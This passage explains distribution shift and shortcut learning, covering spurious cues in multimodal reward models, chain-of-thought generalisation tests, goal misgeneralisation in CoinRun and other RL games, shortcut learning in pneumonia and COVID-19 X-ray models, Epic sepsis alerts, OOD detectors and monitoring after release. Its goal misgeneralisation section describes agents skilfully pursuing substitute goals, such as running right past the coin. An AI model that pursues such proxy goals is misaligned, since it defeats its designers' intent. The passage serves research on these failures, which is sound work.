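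Pictures mattered very little on the in-distribution tests, where reward models trained and tested without them were only 1.2 points less accurate. The POVID dataset shows how this can happen. Its worse answers are good answers with false details inserted, and those details often have nothing to do with the question. A model can learn to spot them from the text alone, and a text-only model reached 99.5% on POVID. The standard model trained on POVID scored 100% on new POVID examples, but only 47.8% on one of the other datasets.

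This resembles the experiment of Shah and colleagues with stacked digits and photographs, in which networks used only the digits. The remedy here was to train a text-only model alongside the full one and compare their losses on each example. The full model's loss on the example then gets the weight

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{text}}}{\ell_{\text{text}}+\ell_{\text{full}}}$$

If the full model's loss on an example is 0.2, the example's weight is 0.91 when the text-only model's loss is 2 and 0.09 when it is 0.02. Training therefore concentrates on examples that require the picture. Average accuracy over the six OOD tests rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while ID accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The method needs no group labels, but the user must know which part of the input contains the spurious cues.

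The difference also matters when people use the reward model to choose answers. In one test, a vision-language model wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. GPT-4o graded the answers. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of visual questions, the vision-language model scored 43.4 without selection, 39.9 when a standard reward model trained on the RLHF-V dataset picked the answers, and 44.5 when the corrected one did.

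### Chains of thought on strings of letters

Language models often solve problems better if they first write out intermediate steps, called chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked whether these steps reflect general rules or imitate patterns in the training data. To control the training data completely, they trained small language models from scratch on puzzles with strings of letters.

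The main puzzles use two transformations. "Rotate" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Move" takes the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model receives a string and a sequence of transformations, and has to write the intermediate result and then the final answer. On combinations of transformations from the training data, the models got every new string right. On other combinations, the results were strange:

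| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–move, move–rotate | Move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–move | Move–rotate | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, the model wrote the steps in the order it had learned, which was wrong, but still reached the right answer because rotating and moving turn APPLE into CCYRN in either order. When the researchers added a transformation for which the order matters and reversed the order, the model got no steps or answers right. In the first row, the model wrote the right first step and then apparently finished as it would have in a familiar combination.

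Zhao and colleagues also changed the length and format of the puzzles. A model trained only on four-letter strings solved none of the puzzles with three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four. Randomly inserting, deleting or replacing parts of the prompt also lowered accuracy, and insertions lowered it most.

They then trained two existing language models on the same kind of puzzle:

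| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of puzzle as in training | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of familiar transformations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| One step instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the prompt | 32.3% | 10.0% |

These experiments show that a model can write fluent, correct-looking steps and have perfect in-distribution accuracy without having learned the general rule. This conclusion is unusually secure because the models were trained from scratch, so we know exactly what was in the training data.

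These results are much weaker evidence about the limits of language models in general. A model can learn three combinations as three separate rules, and training on four-letter strings does little to favour a rule that works for every length. Some tests also used transformations that never occurred in training. A model trained from scratch cannot infer what an unfamiliar symbol stands for, so its score of 0% on those tests was inevitable. The existing models had much broader training, but intensive training on one narrow puzzle may have made them worse at using what they had learned. The model quickly learned a previously unseen combination when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the data in further training.

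The theory in the paper doesn't settle the matter either. If the loss lies between 0 and $B$, the paper bounds the test risk by

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Here $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For a combination that never occurs in training, $\Delta = 1$, so the bound is at least $2B$, twice the largest possible loss. It is therefore consistent with complete failure and with perfect success. The last term also applies Hoeffding's inequality to the training examples, although training chose the model to fit them.

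Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how far test data is from the training data of proprietary models, because that training data is secret. Benchmarks of unfamiliar tasks can give more direct evidence about those models. One such benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive puzzle environments that people can solve. Frontier models scored very low on it when it was released in 2026.

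High scores on such a benchmark would be evidence against the claim that language models always fail on unfamiliar tasks, but they wouldn't show how far the models generalise from their training data. Developers may have trained the models on similar puzzles, which would bring the test closer to the training distribution, much as drawings on the web did for CLIP.

### The agent that ran past the coin

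In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, and training makes actions that lead to reward more likely. Under shift, the agent may stop doing anything sensible, or it may still act skilfully but towards something other than the reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied the second failure, which they call goal misgeneralisation, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

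Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. A computer generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

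The designers specified the reward correctly, but "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level. The coin's position was a spurious feature, and the training set had no minority group.

How often the agent gets the coin is a poor measure of this failure, because an agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The study suggests that the standard agent may have done slightly better because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava.

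Because the levels end at a wall, the agent may have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. Training also uses a critic, a second component that predicts future reward to guide the learning of the component that chooses actions. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them, so the two components had learned different substitutes for the coin.

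More varied training greatly reduced the problem, and placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels was enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level also worked, even for coins far outside that range.

The 2% result contrasts with Waterbirds, where a minority group of about 1% did not prevent the failure. One possible reason is that Waterbirds had fewer distinct minority examples. It had only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, which a network can memorise, whereas 2% of the 100,000 levels used to train the *CoinRun* agent would be 2,000.

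In some games, a little variety in training was not enough. In one maze, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went to the gem 89% of the time, so they had relied more on colour than on shape, although the training data favoured neither.

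In a game with keys and chests, the substitute goal was collecting keys, which was a means to the real goal of opening chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

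To define goal misgeneralisation precisely, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal $R$, and the other is that it follows some fixed rule $d$ with no goal:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ are the prior probabilities of the goals and rules. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old location was about eight million times more probable under the $p_{\text{agt}}$ explanation than under the $p_{\text{dev}}$ explanation. For a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed, the $p_{\text{dev}}$ explanation was more than ten times as probable as the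 $p_{\text{agt}}$ explanation.

A network can meet the definition without explicitly representing a goal, and the experiments don't show that it does so. The sums also become intractable in large environments, so the diagnosis in CoinRun relies on behavioural tests like the passable wall.

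## Deploying a model beyond its training distribution

Researchers could move the coin to find out what the CoinRun agent had learned. A hospital can't change its patients to test a model, so it often discovers what the model relies on only when the model is used on patients from somewhere else. Medicine has some of the best records of how models perform in new settings, because doctors usually make their own diagnosis, which researchers can compare with the model's prediction.

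### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

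A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai did no worse on X-rays from Indiana than on new ones from either training source. Its AUC was 0.815 in Indiana, 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. When the NIH and Mount Sinai test images were pooled, its AUC rose to 0.931 because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of NIH's. About nine in ten of the positive test images came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of the negative ones from NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

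Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH's X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right revealed the hospital, but so did most of the image. On average, 35.7 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the tokens would not have removed the spurious feature.

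To test whether pneumonia models use this information, the researchers built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every dataset, but its distribution between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
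| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced dataset produced the lowest score on the ordinary test and the highest in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so each figure in the last column has an uncertainty of about ±0.09. The order within that column is therefore less certain than the gap between the two columns.

A model trained and used at a single hospital can still have the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

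### COVID-19 and the edges of the picture

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on a similar dataset. All 408 positive images came from a collection taken from scientific publications and websites, and all 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. An image's source therefore determines its label in this dataset, so anything that distinguishes the two collections also predicts the disease.

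The networks did well on new images from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models had the same problem. DeGrave and colleagues also considered whether concept shift explained the gap, since the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some infected patients might have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

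They then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, which changed the predictions in the expected direction and by more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the picture also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, although a patient's position in the frame has no bearing on the disease.

Some of these cues also worked in Spain. In both datasets, patient positioning differed between positive and negative images, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease. This is an inference, because they measured the half that disappeared but not how much of the remainder came from cues like these. They have stronger support for their point that a model can pass a test at a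 new hospital while using a shortcut that also works there.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, it flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only about 12% of flagged patients had sepsis.

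Epic had claimed better results, but distribution shift may not explain the difference. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which his team considered imprecise, and the two analyses also timed its onset differently. A model can seem to fail at a new site because researchers there measure a different outcome.

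Performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first Epic sepsis model found AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, cancer patients and patients with several conditions.

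Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. They set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of the sepsis cases:

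| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases with no usable score before onset | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second version did better than the first at all four sites, where the first had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. Part of that advantage may come from the choice of label. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* states that Epic trained the second version on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition, and Wong, Currey and colleagues used the same definition to evaluate both versions.

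The sites still differed after local adjustment. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer cases than it did with its own threshold of 14. The researchers suggest that the model is better at predicting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital, which made up more of the cases at Emory and MetroHealth. All four sites had adjusted the model, so the study can't show how much the adjustment helped.

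### What an OOD detector measures

An OOD detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold, so that a person can take over. Developers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary inputs. The simplest detectors use the classifier's confidence and flag an input if no class gets a high probability. Others compare the network's internal features, $\phi(x)$, with those of the training data. A common choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

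$$\min_c\ (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features. A deviation counts for more in directions where the training data vary little.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither classifier confidence nor feature distance measures whether an input came from a different distribution. Low confidence indicates uncertainty about which training class an input belongs to, and a large distance indicates unusual features. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis detector, which uses feature distance, separated the dogs from pictures of the three training classes with an AUC of only 0.537, because training had not required features that distinguish dogs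 from cats. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, confidence-based detectors accepted more than 60% of the out-of-distribution pictures on average.

They also found problems with the usual remedies:

- Measuring the model's uncertainty about its own weights becomes less useful as the training set grows, because that uncertainty shrinks even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.
- Training the classifier to be unsure about a collection of outliers improved detection on most of their tests, but cost more than 10% in accuracy on altered pictures of the classes it was supposed to recognise.
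- Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the training examples of that class resembled the inputs that turned up later. With cups and skyscrapers as the examples, a network recognised bottles as foreign but not hamsters.

Modelling the density of ordinary data, $p(x)$, doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues give an example with two normal distributions of standard deviation 1, where ordinary data have mean 0 and new data have mean 2. The correct density model gives higher anomaly scores to numbers farther from 0 in either direction, and its AUC is 0.855. A badly wrong model with its mean far to the left gives higher scores to larger numbers, and its AUC is 0.921. The best detector depends on where the new data lie, which can't be learned from the ordinary data.

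The best defence of detectors is that some do a narrower job very well. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks on a version of Waterbirds in which 70% of the birds stood on their usual background. They then tested several detectors on two kinds of picture without a waterbird or landbird. One kind showed only a familiar land or water background. The other came from unrelated collections, such as pictures of house numbers. These are the shares that each detector wrongly accepted:

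| Detector | Unrelated pictures | Familiar backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 47.5% | 74.7% |
| Energy score (from the classifier's raw scores) | 37.4% | 74.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.8% | 69.4% |
| Gram matrices (correlations between features) | 0.7% | 58.3% |

The feature-based detectors caught nearly all the unrelated pictures, but every detector accepted most of the empty backgrounds. The network labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds. Spurious correlation only partly explains these errors, because the energy score still accepted 59.9% of the empty backgrounds when background and label were uncorrelated in training. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes a detector designed for training data with unknown spurious correlations.

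A cow on sand is harder to detect as unusual than an empty beach, because both the animal and the background are familiar. Suppose the minority group, animals on the less common background for their species, makes up a share $q$ of ordinary data. A detector that rejects 5% of ordinary data can reject at most $0.05/q$ of that group. In the cows and camels example, $q$ is 10%, so the detector can reject at most half of the group. After the swap, every animal belongs to the minority group, so the detector accepts at least half of them. A confidence-based detector does even worse if the classifier uses only the background, because the classifier is then as confident about a cow on sand as about a camel on sand.

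Out-of-distribution detectors are useful for inputs that the model should never receive, such as an X-ray of the wrong body part. If the unsuitable inputs are of a known kind, an ordinary classifier may be enough. Zech and colleagues trained a network on a few hundred labelled examples to filter out side-view chest X-rays. It correctly classified 187 of 190 test images from Mount Sinai and all 102 from Indiana.

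### Checks before release

Planning starts with a list of what will differ in use, such as the hospital, the scanner, the mix of patients and the rate of disease. Some of the consequences can be calculated in advance. At a threshold that caught about 95% of pneumonia cases, 27.9% of the X-rays that Zech and colleagues' combined model flagged at NIH and Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with only 1.3% in Indiana. A hospital that knew its disease rate could have predicted most of this fall, because the lower rate in Indiana would by itself have reduced the figure to about 3%. It could not have predicted the rest from that rate, because the rest came from extra false alarms. The model correctly cleared 70.6% of healthy patients at NIH and Mount Sinai but only 23.0% in Indiana.

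This kind of planning also misses events nobody expects. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a rise in sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Nurses at the University of Michigan said the number of alerts felt untenable.

For each difference on the list, developers can look for features whose link to the label might weaken or reverse. They can train a network to predict the hospital or scanner from the image, to see whether that information is available, and compare disease rates between hospitals or scanners, to see whether it would help predict the label. Editing the image, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers, tests whether the diagnostic model uses that information. These checks catch shortcuts that someone has thought of or recorded, but they can miss patterns spread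 across the whole image. A heat map that highlights the lungs doesn't prove that the model uses nothing else, since DeGrave and colleagues' maps sometimes highlighted the lungs as well as the markers.

The next check is to count the patients who break each suspected correlation. In Zech and colleagues' most unbalanced datasets, only 10 of the 1,000 patients with pneumonia came from the hospital where it was rare. In the COVID-19 dataset the count was zero. Reweighting cannot help in that case, and neither can hiding an image's source from the model, because that would hide the diagnosis too. The count should be of patients rather than images, since NIH's 112,120 X-rays came from only 30,805 people. If the count is low, a model may memorise the exceptions. A high count is less informative, because the exceptions may all be easy cases, so geometric skew is still possible.

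A test at the new site catches failures that no one predicted if the results are reported separately for each hospital and patient group. The combined AUC of 0.931 did not reflect the model's performance at either NIH or Mount Sinai. Sepsis models still often lack tests at new sites, according to the review *Transforming sepsis management*. These tests don't catch shortcuts that also work at the new site, and small tests can't detect moderate failures.

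The scores also have to measure the same thing. At Emory, the second Epic model had an AUC of 0.90 when Wong, Currey and colleagues counted each hospital stay once, but 0.76 when they counted every prediction and asked whether sepsis developed at any later point in the stay. Labels also affect scores. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* reports that a model for childhood pneumonia scored higher on outside images than on new images from its own source, because the experts who labelled the outside images had agreed with each other more often.

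### Releasing in stages

A hospital can first run a model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff. This reveals failures on local patients before they affect anyone's care, and it keeps the labels independent of the model. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only after staff order a culture and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts those steps, it can help produce the label used to judge whether the alert was correct.

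The hospitals depended on sepsis alerts, so Wong, Currey and colleagues couldn't run both Epic models silently. Instead, the new version sent alerts while the old one ran in the background. Sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels, which suggests the alerts had little effect on the labels. A silent trial does not show how staff will respond to alerts, so a hospital would still need a limited live release, for example on one ward.

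Both stages require a sample of patients with reliable labels, including patients the model did not flag. Checking only the alerts would show how many were false but not how many cases the model missed. The samples also need to be large. At Emory, about 3.5% of encounters in the study involved sepsis, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 35 cases. If the model caught 60% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 16 percentage points, and a fall to 50% could easily go unnoticed.

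### Interpreting a change after release

Software can monitor the inputs and the number of alerts every day without labels. This catches a new scanner, a missing laboratory value or a sudden change in the mix of patients, but it doesn't show whether the predictions have become less accurate. More sepsis alerts during a pandemic could mean that more patients were developing sepsis, which would call for more staff, or that a new disease was producing similar measurements, which would call for a different model.

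Whether the software detects a shift also depends on which inputs it monitors. In the cows and camels example, separate charts of animals and backgrounds would not show the swap, because only the combinations change. Monitoring the combinations would catch it, if someone knew which ones to monitor.

To tell whether the inputs or their relation to the label has changed, the hospital has to compare recent outcomes with earlier ones for similar patients, as Cai and colleagues do in their decomposition. Even with labels, the cause of a drop in performance can remain unclear. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* describes a model whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger and more recent test set. The researchers considered X-ray date, vaccination, age, sex and disease severity, and concluded that the model may simply not have generalised well.

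### Abstaining, retraining or withdrawing

A model can abstain by passing a case to a person instead of making a prediction. If a wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of $c$, the model should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds $c$. This works well for ambiguous cases if the model's probabilities are accurate, but it fails when the model is confidently wrong. With $c = 0.2$, the background classifier would never abstain, even after the swap, because it is 90% confident in every answer.

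Evaluations also have to include the cases where a model abstains. Epic recommends ignoring its second model's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of the cases there rather than 60%. A hospital could reduce abstentions by doing blood tests sooner, without changing the model.

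Retraining is the natural response when the relation between inputs and labels has changed and enough new labels are available. But adding data from a second hospital may teach the model to recognise the hospital, as happened in the pneumonia example, unless the disease rates are balanced first. The old model's alerts may also have influenced the new labels. A retrained model therefore needs the same checks as a new one, including another silent trial.

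Withdrawing a model makes sense if its errors do more harm than its correct predictions do good, or if the hospital can't obtain the labels to find out. Replacing a model with a better one is an easier decision, but it can be slow. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model, according to the company. With the second version, staff would still have to assess between 21 and 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but not make the remaining ones more accurate. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives, which a hospital would need to know to judge whether they are worth the work.
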